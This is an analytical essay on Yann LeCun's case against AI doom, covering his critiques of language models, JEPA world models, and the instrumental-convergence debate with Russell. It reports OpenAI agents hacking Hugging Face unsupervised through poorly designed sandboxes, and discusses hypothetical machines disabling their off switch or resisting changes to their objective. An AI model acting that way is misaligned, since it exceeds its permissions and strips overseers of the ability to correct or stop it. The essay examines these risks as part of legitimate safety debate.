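# Yann LeCun's case against AI doom and for open-source AI

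## Who LeCun is and what he denies

Yann LeCun is a French-American computer scientist, born near Paris in 1960, who did much of the early work behind deep learning, the neural-network technology behind current AI. At Bell Labs, from 1988, he developed convolutional neural networks, which find patterns in an image by passing small learned filters across it. He helped build a system that NCR and other companies used to read bank cheques. He joined New York University as a professor in 2003 and still holds a chair there. In 2013 Facebook, now Meta, hired him to found its AI research laboratory, FAIR. He ran it until 2017, according to Dartmouth's short biography *Yann LeCun*, and was the company's chief AI scientist from 2018 to 2025. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who now warn that AI could wipe out humanity. LeCun thinks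 they are wrong about that risk.

He left Meta at the end of 2025. Former employees had described FAIR to Fortune (2025) as "dying a slow death" while Meta favoured commercial teams over long-term research. That December he founded Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs (AMI Labs) in Paris, with himself as executive chairman and Alexandre LeBrun as chief executive. LeBrun came from Nabla, a health-technology company that will get first access to AMI's work (Smith, 2025). In March 2026 investors including Bezos Expeditions and Nvidia put $1.03 billion into the company's seed round, which valued it at $3.5 billion before the investment. The money funds research on world models, which are learned models that predict how the state of the world will change, especially after an action. The company expects to have nothing to sell for about five years.

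LeCun has had something to gain from his opinions in both jobs. At Meta he argued for open release while the company was giving away its Llama models, and AMI Labs will succeed only if its rivals' approach stops making progress. In Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), he said "Don't listen to CEOs," because they have a "vested interest" in making their own products sound powerful. The same warning applies to him as an executive chairman. That is a reason to check his claims rather than dismiss them. He made most of them before AMI Labs existed, and his low opinion of language models can't have pleased Meta, which was spending heavily on them.

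### The terms of the dispute

Existential risk, in this debate, is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. The term covers a world in which people survive but no longer decide anything. Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers or users intend.

A large language model (LLM), such as Claude or a model in the GPT series, is a neural network that developers train first to predict the next piece of text and then to answer questions, reason or act. Releasing a model with open weights means publishing its trained parameters, the numbers that encode what it has learned, so that anyone can run and modify it. Full open source also requires releasing code and information about the training data.

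Most people in the field speak of artificial general intelligence, or AGI. LeCun prefers "human-level AI", meaning machines that match people across the things people do, because he denies that human intelligence is general. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he argues that evolution fitted human intelligence to survival, and that a species with truly general intelligence would not lose at chess to a $30 gadget.

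### What he grants

LeCun thinks superhuman machines are possible. He told Manyika that there was "no question in my mind" that machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains, science included. He is relaxed about machines that do research better than people. "We will still be their boss," he said, and he compared the relationship to that of a PhD adviser and a student, except that the student is supposed to become autonomous in the end. But he thinks getting there will take several conceptual breakthroughs, and he told Axios that current methods would not produce human-level AI "for quite a while".

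LeCun does not call AI harmless either. In a lecture that Brown University (2026) wrote up in April, he complained that almost none of today's agents, systems that take actions in the world, can predict the results of their actions. He said this was a bad way to act and "might be dangerous".

LeCun rejects the idea that superhuman AI could arrive suddenly. At a press event in Seoul on October 12, 2026, he called an AI takeover science fiction and gave several reasons (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). He said that current AI isn't smart enough to control humanity. He also said that progress comes gradually and in many fields, so no superhuman AI could appear out of nowhere and rule. Finally, he argued that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building a jet. The first reason holds only until AI gets smart enough. The second is more durable, since gradual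 progress gives engineers time to find faults in weaker systems before they build stronger ones. But it protects mainly against a sudden takeover. People could also hand over control a little at a time, and that would fall under the definition of existential risk just as a sudden takeover would.

After interviewing LeCun for Fortune, Forlini (2026) reported in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that he isn't worried "at all" about extinction. The headline applies the more famous phrase, "zero concerns", to extinction, but in the article Forlini uses it for LeCun's view of the recent incidents with rogue AI agents. Constantin (2026), in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, also applies "at all" to extinction and "zero concerns" to the incidents.

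The worst of the incidents he discussed took place in July 2026, when OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, without a human directing them. LeCun said the agents did "exactly what they've been asked to do" and that their sandboxes, the sealed environments meant to contain them, were "leaky and horribly designed". He called the episodes "totally preventable". Perhaps they were, but OpenAI didn't prevent this one, and LeCun himself says that many AI labs lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. That belief is awkward for his case, because the dispute over existential risk is about both whether a competent builder could keep a powerful machine under control and what the actual builders will do.

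### The public record, 2023 to 2026

The dispute became public in March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, organised an open letter, dated March 22, whose signatories asked for a six-month halt to developing any system more powerful than GPT-4. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* (2023) counted more than 1,800 signatures by the end of the month. Bengio signed the letter, but LeCun tweeted, "Nope. I did not sign this letter. I disagree with its premise." He later deleted the tweet, according to IoT World Today's *Musk, Wozniak Support Pausing the Training of ‘Powerful’ AI* (2023).

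He explained his position in an online discussion with Andrew Ng, another prominent machine-learning researcher. ETCentric's *Mixed Reactions to ‘Pause’ on AI Models Larger than GPT-4* (2023) reported that both called a pause "premature". Ng estimated that AGI was 30 to 50 years away and saw no use in a six-month delay. LeCun compared the proposal to inventing the seat belt before the car. In *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*, he guessed that some signatories feared that somebody would one day turn on an AGI and it would eliminate humanity at short notice, though he thought few people really believed this.

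In a Facebook exchange that spring with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, reproduced in *transcript and brief response to twitter conversation*, LeCun wrote that his fellow laureates Bengio and Hinton didn't believe AI would kill everyone "with any significant probability" either. Aaronson replied that Bengio had signed the pause letter and that Hinton had called the prospect "not inconceivable".

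A better answer came in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio head the list of signatories, but LeCun did not sign. The statement gives no probability, so a signatory could have had a small one in mind. Still, people don't usually ask for a risk to be made a global priority alongside nuclear war if they consider it negligible, so LeCun had misjudged his colleagues.

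On June 22, 2023, LeCun took part in the Munk Debate in Toronto on the motion "AI research and development poses an existential threat" (Munk Debates, *Artificial Intelligence Debate*, 2023). Bengio and Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, spoke for the motion, and LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, spoke against it. The fullest summary of their positions is in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023) by von Wendt, who openly favors Bengio and Tegmark.

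On this account Tegmark put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10 percent and argued that nobody may simply assume that superhuman AI will be safe, or that it will never come. Bengio said that ChatGPT and GPT-4 had changed his mind about how far off such machines were, and now thought they might take 5 to 20 years. (A figure of 10 to 50 percent sometimes goes round as Bengio's estimate of catastrophe. He corrected this in a comment: it was the chance of superhuman AI, from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop.)

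Mitchell and LeCun both opposed the motion but disagreed about almost everything else. Mitchell held that AI would stay below human level for a long time and that talk of extinction was ungrounded speculation that distracted from present harms. LeCun accepted that superhuman AI was coming, though important pieces were still missing. He argued that it would be safe because nobody would build it otherwise, that it would be docile, and that if criminals used AI, the good guys would have better AI. He put the existential risk at about the same level as the risk of an asteroid wiping people out, which Tegmark gave as one in 100 million.

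Before the debate, 67 percent of the audience supported the motion, 33 percent opposed it, and 92 percent said they might change their minds. The video ends with a result of 61 to 39, but the voting system had broken down, so the organisers asked for votes by email and later posted a tally of 64 to 36. Munk Debates awards victory to the side that gains ground, so LeCun and Mitchell won by three points, although the audience still disagreed with them by almost two to one. Von Wendt could not establish how many people answered the email, and a shift that small could easily reflect who replied. Munk Debates (2023) said that only 3 percent of the audience had changed their opinions, but three points is the net movement, and any number of people may have switched in both directions. The vote is no evidence about the existential threat and very little evidence about persuasion.

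The Future of Life Institute made a much stronger demand in October 2025. The Statement on Superintelligence, reprinted in the institute's newsletter, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Hinton and Bengio signed again, as BetaKit's *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call* (2025) reported.

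LeCun seems to have made no direct reply. The Decoder's coverage of the statement instead cited his earlier attack on Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, for publicly warning of AGI while building it. But LeCun's position isn't hard to infer. A few weeks later he was founding a company to build the kind of machine he thinks leads to human-level intelligence, and a year later, in Seoul, he opposed calls from Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman for slower development.

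### "Preposterous" and "premature"

LeCun has been making two claims in these exchanges, often in the same breath, and they need different evidence.

One of his claims is that the fear is preposterous. In June 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023) quoted him calling an existential threat "preposterously ridiculous". By October 2024 he was calling it "complete B.S." in a Wall Street Journal interview, which TechSpot quoted in its headline, *Meta's AI chief Yann LeCun calls AI apocalypse fears "complete B.S."* (2024). This is a claim about probability, and it has to hold for the powerful machines he expects in the future as well as for those on sale today. It doesn't depend on how fast AI is moving. It needs many reasons to think that very capable machines will stay under human control, even when their builders are careless or malicious, because a probability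 of one in 100 million leaves almost no room for error.

The other claim is that the fear is premature. On Twitter in 2023 he compared discussions of AI safety to discussions of airliner safety in 1890. He argued that it is too early to debate risks or safety mechanisms until somebody has a basic design for a system that could credibly reach human level. Somebody could accept this claim about timing and still think that the eventual danger is grave. The claim would be weaker if today's systems were closer to human level than he believes, or if safety research on them carried over to their successors. It also depends on how long safety research takes. LeCun has said that world models, his own preferred route, may need about a decade to mature. If he is right, there is also roughly a decade to work out how to make them safe, which may not be more time than that work needs.

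The two claims are hard to reconcile. Nobody in 1890 could have promised that airliners would be safe. Similarly, if the design of human-level AI is still unknown, a confident estimate of "one in 100 million" is as speculative as one of "10 percent".

LeCun has a two-part reply. He believes he does know the design in outline, and that it includes controls. He also expects AI to become safe the way other technologies have: engineers build a prototype, try it on a small scale, fix what goes wrong and deploy it more widely, and then governments set standards. That procedure works well for failures that people notice and survive. His critics object that people might not get a second attempt with a machine able to resist correction. Much of the disagreement is over whether such a machine could be built before anyone had seen a smaller version of the problem.

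### Four claims and how they depend on each other

Underneath the slogans LeCun's case consists of four claims.

1. LLMs fall short. There is "simply not a path to human-level intelligence" through them, he said at the VivaTech conference in 2026, as quoted in French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* (2026). He kept to this in November, after a mathematician at Anthropic had announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. AI still can't do physical things that a child picks up naturally, he pointed out, according to Zoom Tech's *La super-intelligence est-elle déjà parmi nous ?* (2026).
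2. Intelligence brings no drive to dominate.
3. Engineers can make machines controllable by design.
4. Releasing AI openly is safer than keeping it closed.

LeCun's claim about LLMs supports calling fears of AI doom "premature", but gives very little support to calling them "preposterous". He could be wrong about LLMs and still be right that intelligent machines will do as they are told. But his proposed controls are designed for a different kind of machine, so if LLMs reach human level first, his safety design will be for a system that nobody is using.

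LeCun's dismissal of AI doom as "preposterous" rests on his claims that machines won't naturally want to dominate and that engineers can design them to be controllable. Either claim would help his case on its own. Designers would have less to restrain in a machine with no wish to dominate, although it could still do great damage while carrying out a task somebody gave it. If engineers could reliably control machines by design, natural drives would matter little. But LeCun claims only that engineers *can* build controllable machines, and his conclusion that the risk is negligible requires them to do so every time.

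LeCun's case for openness depends on his other three claims more than he tends to admit. For present models, the case is easier to make if LLMs are as limited as he says. For human-level machines, it requires controls that still work after anyone has downloaded and edited the weights, which is much harder to achieve than controls that work in the laboratory that designed them. Only his political argument, that a few companies should not control the systems through which everyone gets information, does not depend on the other claims.

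## Why he thinks language models will not reach human-level intelligence

LeCun's case against LLMs has changed much less in three years than the models have. In *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides for a talk at MIT on July 21, 2023, he called LLMs' performance "amazing" but said they were "doomed". He has mainly relied on three arguments: errors compound as a model writes, text contains too little information about the world, and LLMs have no world model for continuous, noisy input such as video. The first looks weaker now than when he made it, and the second doesn't work as he states it, but the third is still a serious argument.

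### Errors that compound

LLMs are autoregressive, meaning that they produce their output one piece at a time, each conditioned on the pieces before it. The pieces are tokens, which are words or parts of words. LeCun pictures every possible answer as a path through a tree, with the correct answers forming a much smaller tree inside it. Suppose each new token has a probability e of leaving the smaller tree for good. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

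P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

If e is 0.01, an answer of 100 tokens has a 37 percent chance of being right. An answer of 1,000 tokens, about a page and a half, has a one in 23,000 chance. LeCun concluded on his slide that this was "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

The formula assumes that every token has the same, independent chance of being wrong. In practice errors cluster, because a model will get many tokens wrong if it misinterprets the question and may get none wrong otherwise. If nine of ten 1,000-token answers are flawless and the tenth has 100 wrong tokens, the average error rate is still 1 percent, but 90 percent of the answers are right.

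The formula also assumes that a model can't recover from an error. A false statement in a finished answer does make that answer wrong, but current models usually work through a hard problem before they answer, and they can notice and replace a wrong line as they work. If a model catches and corrects 99 percent of its errors, e falls to 0.0001, and the 1,000-token answer is correct about 90 percent of the time.

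LeCun's curve still applies at the lower error rate, where the chance of success falls to 37 percent at 10,000 tokens and is negligible at 100,000. So it matters how fast developers can reduce uncorrected errors, and the evaluation group METR measures something close to that. Its "time horizon" is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) put the best public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. If, for illustration, a 27-hour task takes a model 100,000 tokens, even odds of success imply one fatal error in roughly 144,000 tokens. At LeCun's 1 percent error rate, a model would be down to even odds after 69 tokens.

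He also complained that an LLM does a fixed amount of computation per token and so can't think longer about a harder question. But a model can write more tokens before it answers, which is how current models do more computation on harder problems.

### Is text too thin?

LeCun's second argument compares an LLM with a small child. At the RAISE Summit in Paris in July 2026, he said that the public text on the internet comes to roughly 10^14 bytes, about as much data as reaches a child's visual cortex in the first four years of life (French Tech Journal, *LeCun at RAISE*, 2026). The numbers are plausible. A child who is awake for 11 hours a day has about 16,000 waking hours in four years, so 10^14 bytes is 1.7 megabytes a second. As for the text, developers trained the open models Llama-3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B on 15 to 18 trillion tokens, or 60 to 72 trillion bytes at four bytes a token.

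The two byte counts are therefore equal. Yet LeCun concluded, according to Dina (2026) in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, that a child learns more about the world by watching than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online. The byte counts can't support this, because a camera pointed at a wall for four years would also collect 10^14 bytes. Video is very repetitive, whereas text contains what people thought worth writing down after they had looked. Children born blind learn to speak and reason without any visual input. LeCun's own design, described below, depends on discarding most visual detail.

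A better version of the argument is that people rarely write down what everybody knows. On Lex Fridman's podcast in January 2022, LeCun said that no text explains that an object on a table will move when somebody pushes the table, and that no model trained on text, however powerful, would ever learn it. In 2023, GPT-4 could answer questions like that.

His own company has since produced evidence that text contains more information about the visual world than he suggests. In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) trained a small, 109-million-parameter text model on the text that accompanies 940 million web images. They trained it to give matching representations to two descriptions of the same scene, rather than to predict the next token. They then measured its agreement with DINOv2, a model trained only on images, about which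 items resemble each other. The score is the share of each item's ten nearest neighbours that the two models have in common. The small model scored 0.184, while Qwen2.5-72B, 660 times larger, scored 0.154. On the same text, next-token prediction needed 42 times as many training samples to reach the same level of agreement.

This supports LeCun's low opinion of next-token prediction, at least as a way to learn what things look like. It also suggests that the training method was a bigger problem than the text. Both scores are low, though, and many of these texts were written to describe pictures. The theory doesn't cover models that predict the effects of actions, which are the kind LeCun most wants.

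Developers no longer train their leading models on text alone. According to the Chinese financial site JRJ, LeCun acknowledged in Seoul in October 2026 that LLMs also learn effectively from images and video, but said they still have no reliable grasp of cause and effect in the physical world.

### The house cat and the teenage driver

His best argument starts from what animals and children can do. "Any house cat can plan very highly complex actions," he said in a talk quoted in IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*. He pointed out in his MIT slides that any 10-year-old can learn to clear the dinner table and fill the dishwasher in minutes, and any 17-year-old can learn to drive in 20 hours of practice. No robot could do the first, and no car could drive itself everywhere. He gave almost the same examples in Seoul, and Nam (2026), in *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing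 world model*, quoted him as saying that language "turns out to be easy".

LeCun argues that an LLM can assign a probability to every possible next token because it chooses from a fixed vocabulary. But nobody can list all the possible next frames of a video, and much of their detail, such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree, is unpredictable. A model that has to produce every pixel must therefore make details up. LeCun told the RAISE audience that LLMs are "completely useless, essentially" on real signals from video or industrial sensors.

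The comparison with the teenager leaves out the 17 years before the first driving lesson. LeCun would agree, since he thinks the teenager acquires a world model in those years. But then whatever a robot learned before its own 20 hours of practice, including from text, should count too. The lack of capable robots isn't good evidence about LLMs in particular either, because robots also lack good hands and a sense of touch, and there is little recorded robot data to train on. Most work on self-driving cars hasn't used LLMs, so if no car can drive everywhere, that shows driving is hard for every method tried so far.

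### The exchange with Hassabis

The meaning of "human-level" is disputed. In December 2025, on the podcast *The Information Bottleneck*, LeCun repeated his view that human intelligence is specialised and called the concept of general intelligence "complete BS". Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect", The Decoder reported. Hassabis said LeCun had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He argued that no finite mind is good at everything, but that a brain can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. LeCun answered that the disagreement was largely about vocabulary, since he objects to using "general" to mean "human-level". The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence"* covers a paper he later co-wrote proposing the new term.

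LeCun has a point that "general" is the wrong word for human intelligence, but this barely supports his argument. If human intelligence is specialised, a machine could match it without being general, which if anything makes human-level intelligence easier to reach. A machine that outdid people at everything they do would be just as hard to control, whatever it was called.

LeCun and Hassabis were closer on LLMs. Fortune (2026) reported that at Davos in January 2026 both said LLMs were not a path to human-level intelligence, and Hassabis called current systems "nowhere near" it. LeCun's view hasn't changed since then, but 程 (2026) reported in October, in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, that Hassabis now expected AGI in two to three years, down from three to five at the start of the year. Hassabis's standard for AGI is also high. He wants an AI that knows only pre-1901 science to derive Einstein's 1905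 papers.

### What he would build instead

LeCun's alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, a network that predicts an abstract representation of missing or future input rather than its pixels or words. One encoder turns what the system has already seen into a set of numbers, and a second does the same for the missing or future part. A predictor then tries to compute the second set from the first, and in a world model it also uses a proposed action. Training reduces the gap between the predicted numbers and the actual ones. The encoders don't have to preserve every detail, so the model can ignore what it can't predict.

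Training can collapse, meaning that the encoders turn every input into the same numbers. Every prediction is then perfect, but the representation contains no information about the inputs. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) describes two standard remedies. One adds penalties that force the numbers to vary between inputs and not to duplicate each other. The other makes the second encoder a slowly updated average of the first, so that training can't push both to give the same output for every input.

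Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), including LeCun, used the averaging method in *V-JEPA 2*. They trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video by hiding patches and having the network predict their representations. They then froze the encoder and trained a new 300-million-parameter predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm, along with a record of the arm's movements. The training did not use information about which task the arm was attempting or whether it succeeded.

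The team gives the model a picture of the goal. The model samples 800 possible actions, predicts where each would lead, and refines the best ones over ten rounds. The robot arm carries out the chosen action, and the process repeats. The team tested the model on arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, with ten trials per task in each. They compared it with Octo, a model that learns by imitating recorded robot movements.

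| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10% | 65% |

They also tried Cosmos, a model that generates video. It took four minutes to choose each action, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2, and never completed a pick-and-place task. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, cites later studies that also favour predicting representations over reconstructing pixels. LeCun seems to be right about that, but it is more an argument against video generators than against LLMs.

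V-JEPA 2 needed a lot of help. For pick-and-place tasks, the team gave it two intermediate pictures, one of the object in the gripper and one of it near its destination. They also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked. Assran and colleagues report that the model's predictions get worse the longer it feeds them back into itself. LeCun's own world model is autoregressive in use, so it has a version of the fault he called unfixable in LLMs.

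In *RoboJEPA*, the most telling JEPA result of 2026, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), working mostly at LeCun's old laboratory at Meta, trained world models of up to 8 billion parameters on data from 12 kinds of robot. During training they made the models predict several steps ahead from their own earlier predictions. Longer runs of these predictions reduced the build-up of errors but did not eliminate it.

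They also found a scaling law, a formula that forecasts how much a model will improve with more computation. For training computation C, the prediction error is

L(C) = E + A·C^(α − γ ln C)

where E is the error that no amount of computation removes, and the team estimates A, α and γ from experiments. They fitted the law to models of up to 2 billion parameters, and it then predicted the error of the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models closely. Scaling laws like this gave LLM developers the confidence to spend so much on bigger models, and now JEPA has one.

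On a real robot arm, the largest model grasped objects in 67 percent of trials, lifted them in 50 percent and completed pick-and-place in 27 percent. It was given only a picture of the final state, so the pick-and-place figure isn't directly comparable with V-JEPA 2's. Success generally rose with model size, but Zholus and colleagues say their models are already close to the limit of their data, and further progress will probably need more varied recordings of robots, not just more parameters. LeCun says data is not the constraint. That may be true for video of the world, but recordings that pair video with a robot's actions are much scarcer, and this team had 6,692 hours of them.

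### How his predictions have fared

In his MIT slides, LeCun described LLMs as good for drafting, polishing style and helping to write code, but not for "Reasoning, planning, math" or for using "tools", such as search engines and calculators. He was describing the models of 2023, but he also said that the underlying fault could not be fixed without a major redesign, which implied that later models of the same design would have the same weaknesses.

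He was wrong about mathematics, since November's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open since 1859, was found with Claude. He was also wrong about tools, since METR's long tasks require models to write and run software for hours. He was at least partly wrong about planning, because a model can't finish a day's work in software without some ability to plan.

According to the slides, LLMs also "cannot be made factual, non-toxic, etc." and "are not controllable". Models still get facts wrong. But 박 reported that LeCun said in Seoul that developers can fine-tune LLMs not to give dangerous answers, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that LLMs are not controllable.

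His remarks about robots have held up best. He wrote, "We do not have robots that can do that," about clearing the dinner table and loading the dishwasher, and he was still saying so in October 2026.

LeCun could reply that the major redesign has happened. Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning to train LLMs, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever led to the good ones. But the models still write one token at a time and still begin by learning to predict text. The slides recommended abandoning generative models, and abandoning reinforcement learning except for repairs when a plan goes wrong. The leading laboratories combined generative models with reinforcement learning, and much of their progress in mathematics and software came from doing so.

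### What the claim is now

In Seoul, LeCun said that current AI merely replays accumulated human knowledge, except in mathematics and software development. This narrows his thesis, because he had previously listed mathematics among the things LLMs were bad at. He still concludes that LLMs will not reach human-level intelligence, but that conclusion now depends almost entirely on his argument about the physical world.

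He explains the exceptions by saying that code and mathematics are predictable sequences. That doesn't fit very well, since nobody could have predicted the text of a proof that mathematicians had failed to find for more than 160 years. A more natural explanation is that a computer can often check code and proofs, which lets a model practise on a huge number of problems. If so, LLMs should also improve at other tasks whose results are easy to check, including robot tasks in a good simulator.

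Results on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which players must work out the rules of unfamiliar games by trying moves, challenge the "replay" part of the claim. The ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) that people could solve every game and that the best models scored under 1 percent. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100 percent with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3 percent with the standard one, according to ARC Prize's results in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). Learning what your moves do in a new game is at least a simple kind of world modelling. But the games are clean and discrete, unlike a kitchen, so LeCun's argument about noisy input still stands.

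The RoboJEPA experiments come closest to testing that argument. Zholus and colleagues ran two vision-language-action models, which take camera images and written instructions and output movements, on the same arm and tasks. One of them, π0.5, completed pick-and-place, the hardest task, in 53 percent of trials, about twice RoboJEPA's rate. But when the task was only to grasp an object, it succeeded in just 5 percent of trials, and when the task was only to lift one, it never succeeded. The team suspects that verbs like "lift" were too rare in its training data. They warn against ranking the models by these scores, because the models received different instructions and training. Still, π0.5's pick-and-place results count against the claim that such models are "completely useless".

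A fair test would use LeCun's own example. A robot in kitchens it has never seen would be asked in ordinary words to clear the table and fill the dishwasher, and testers would count finished jobs and broken plates. A person should first do the chore by remote control of the same robot, to show that its hands are good enough. Then a system built on an LLM and one built on JEPA would each run the robot, with the same robot data and the same few hours of practice. If the LLM system did about as well as a 10-year-old, LeCun's last argument would be seriously weakened. If only the JEPA system did, he would have been right about what he cares about most. If both failed, we could conclude very little about language models from the lack of household robots.

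## Whether intelligent machines would seek control, and whether design can prevent it

LeCun expects machines to surpass people eventually, so even if he is right about LLMs, he needs separate reasons to think later machines won't take control. He argues that machines will have no urge to dominate because nobody will give them one, and that engineers can restrict them to goals and limits that people set.

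### Where a drive to dominate would come from

LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador made the argument about drives in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019). They think the fear of an accidental takeover comes from confusing intelligence with a desire to dominate. Their argument has three premises.

1. The drive to dominate evolved. Our ancestors were social and often violent primates, and dominance helped them reproduce.
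2. Intelligence doesn't produce that drive. It is a means of reaching goals and doesn't supply them.
3. Machines don't go through natural selection, so engineers choose their goals.

Zador and LeCun conclude that a machine won't try to take over unless somebody designs it to.

Evidence from animals supports the claim about intelligence fairly well. Orangutans are among the cleverest animals, but they live mostly alone and the females don't seek dominance. Female Asian elephants cooperate in close groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males fight over mates. If an intelligent animal can lack the urge to dominate, presumably a machine can too.

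The claim that engineers choose a machine's goals is shakier. Nobody writes down an LLM's goals in a form the model has to follow. Developers train it, then test it to see what tendencies it has picked up. LeCun doesn't defend this method. According to *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, a post about his 2023 MIT talk, he thinks autoregressive models are uncontrollable but too weak to be a threat. So the claim applies much better to the machines he wants to build than to existing ones.

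The conclusion also does not follow from the premises, because a machine with no urge to dominate might still take control if doing so helped it achieve another goal.

### The coffee robot

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different goals will share subgoals, such as staying switched on and gaining resources. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argued for it in a Facebook thread with LeCun about the article. A reader copied the thread into *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*.

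Russell imagined a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human might switch the robot off before it gets the coffee, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. Suppose the coffee is worth 1 and the chance that the human switches the robot off is p. The robot's expected reward is 1 − p if it leaves the human alone and 1 if it presses the button. Pressing is therefore better for any p above zero, even though nobody gave the robot hatred, ambition or a survival instinct.

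LeCun answered that one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a powerful machine such an objective without safeguard terms, and compared it to building a car without brakes. He is right in Russell's example. If harming the human carries a penalty H, pressing the button is worth 1 − H, so the robot leaves the human alone whenever H is greater than p.

But Zador then suggested that an omnipotent robot needn't kill anyone, because it could put an impenetrable forcefield around its off switch. The forcefield harms nobody, so the penalty doesn't apply and the robot gets its full reward of 1. Russell pointed out that we also want to avoid a machine nobody can switch off. The engineers could add a penalty for forcefields, and then another for whatever the robot finds next. Richard Mallah, another participant, said there were too many such caveats to write each one into an objective.

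LeCun also replied that the robot has no reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee. That is true, but companies will want machines for jobs that don't end. He said that a second machine built only to neutralise a dangerous one would always win if it had similar computing resources. That assumes people notice the problem in time and that the dangerous machine hasn't gained more resources, but gaining resources is one of the subgoals in dispute.

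He also argued that instrumental subgoals are much weaker than hardwired drives, because otherwise orangutans would dominate each other. But an orangutan living alone has little to gain from dominance. Earning money is a better test of how strong a subgoal can be, because evolution can't have given anyone a drive to do it, yet people spend most of their working lives on it.

LeCun cited Facebook, his employer at the time, as an example of how to fix a bad objective. He said the company had stopped maximising clicks and later stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell replied that this proved his own point, since competent people had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions. Both were right, because Facebook could correct its objective, but only after using the wrong one on a very large number of people.

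LeCun concluded that they might agree that people must be able to update an objective, because nobody can predict all of its effects. He thought they disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a powerful machine whose objective was bad and "(somehow) un-modifiable". Instrumental convergence could explain the "somehow". A machine has a reason to prevent a change to its objective if it expects the change to make it score worse on its present one.

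In *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, Alex Turner complains that nobody in the thread discussed the right question, which is how likely it is that seeking power is the best strategy, or that a machine will learn to seek it. Russell had shown only that seeking power can be optimal. Zador thought killing everyone would be optimal only in vanishingly rare situations. But much less drastic ways of gaining control would also matter.

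### Bengio and Hinton

In 2019 Bengio took a middle position. He thought it reasonable to expect that people would learn to align machines with human values, but he wasn't sure. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be content with a 99.9 percent chance of success, while Russell was not. That difference is large if failure could be fatal. If 100 builders each had an independent 0.1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be about 9.5 percent. Bengio also worried that people would release dangerous AI through stupidity or greed, whatever safeguards were available.

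Bengio has since become more alarmed. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*, reported his warning about machines with their own "preservation goals" within ten years. *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026) reports that he proposed at a summit in Delhi that AI systems should make predictions without having any goal, since goals could give them dangerous drives. LeCun instead wants machines with explicit goals that engineers choose.

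Hinton argues, much as Russell does, that a capable agent has to set subgoals and will soon find that more control helps with nearly all of them. In August 2025 he proposed giving AI something like a mother's instinct to care for her child. LeCun replied on LinkedIn that this was a simplified version of what he had been recommending for years, and named empathy and submission to humans as guardrails. So they roughly agree on what to build into a machine, and the difficulty is how to do it.

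### How objective-driven AI works

LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, describes the design he now calls objective-driven AI. Its main parts are:

- **Perception**, which estimates the current state of the world from sensors.
- **The world model**, which predicts the states that a proposed series of actions would lead to.
- **The intrinsic cost**, a fixed, untrainable module that scores how bad a state is for the machine.
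- **The critic**, a trainable module that estimates intrinsic costs further into the future.
- **The actor**, which proposes actions and searches for the series with the lowest total cost.

Another module, the configurator, adjusts these parts for each task. In simplified form, the machine looks for the actions a₁, a₂, … that minimise

total cost = Σ C(sₜ), where sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ)

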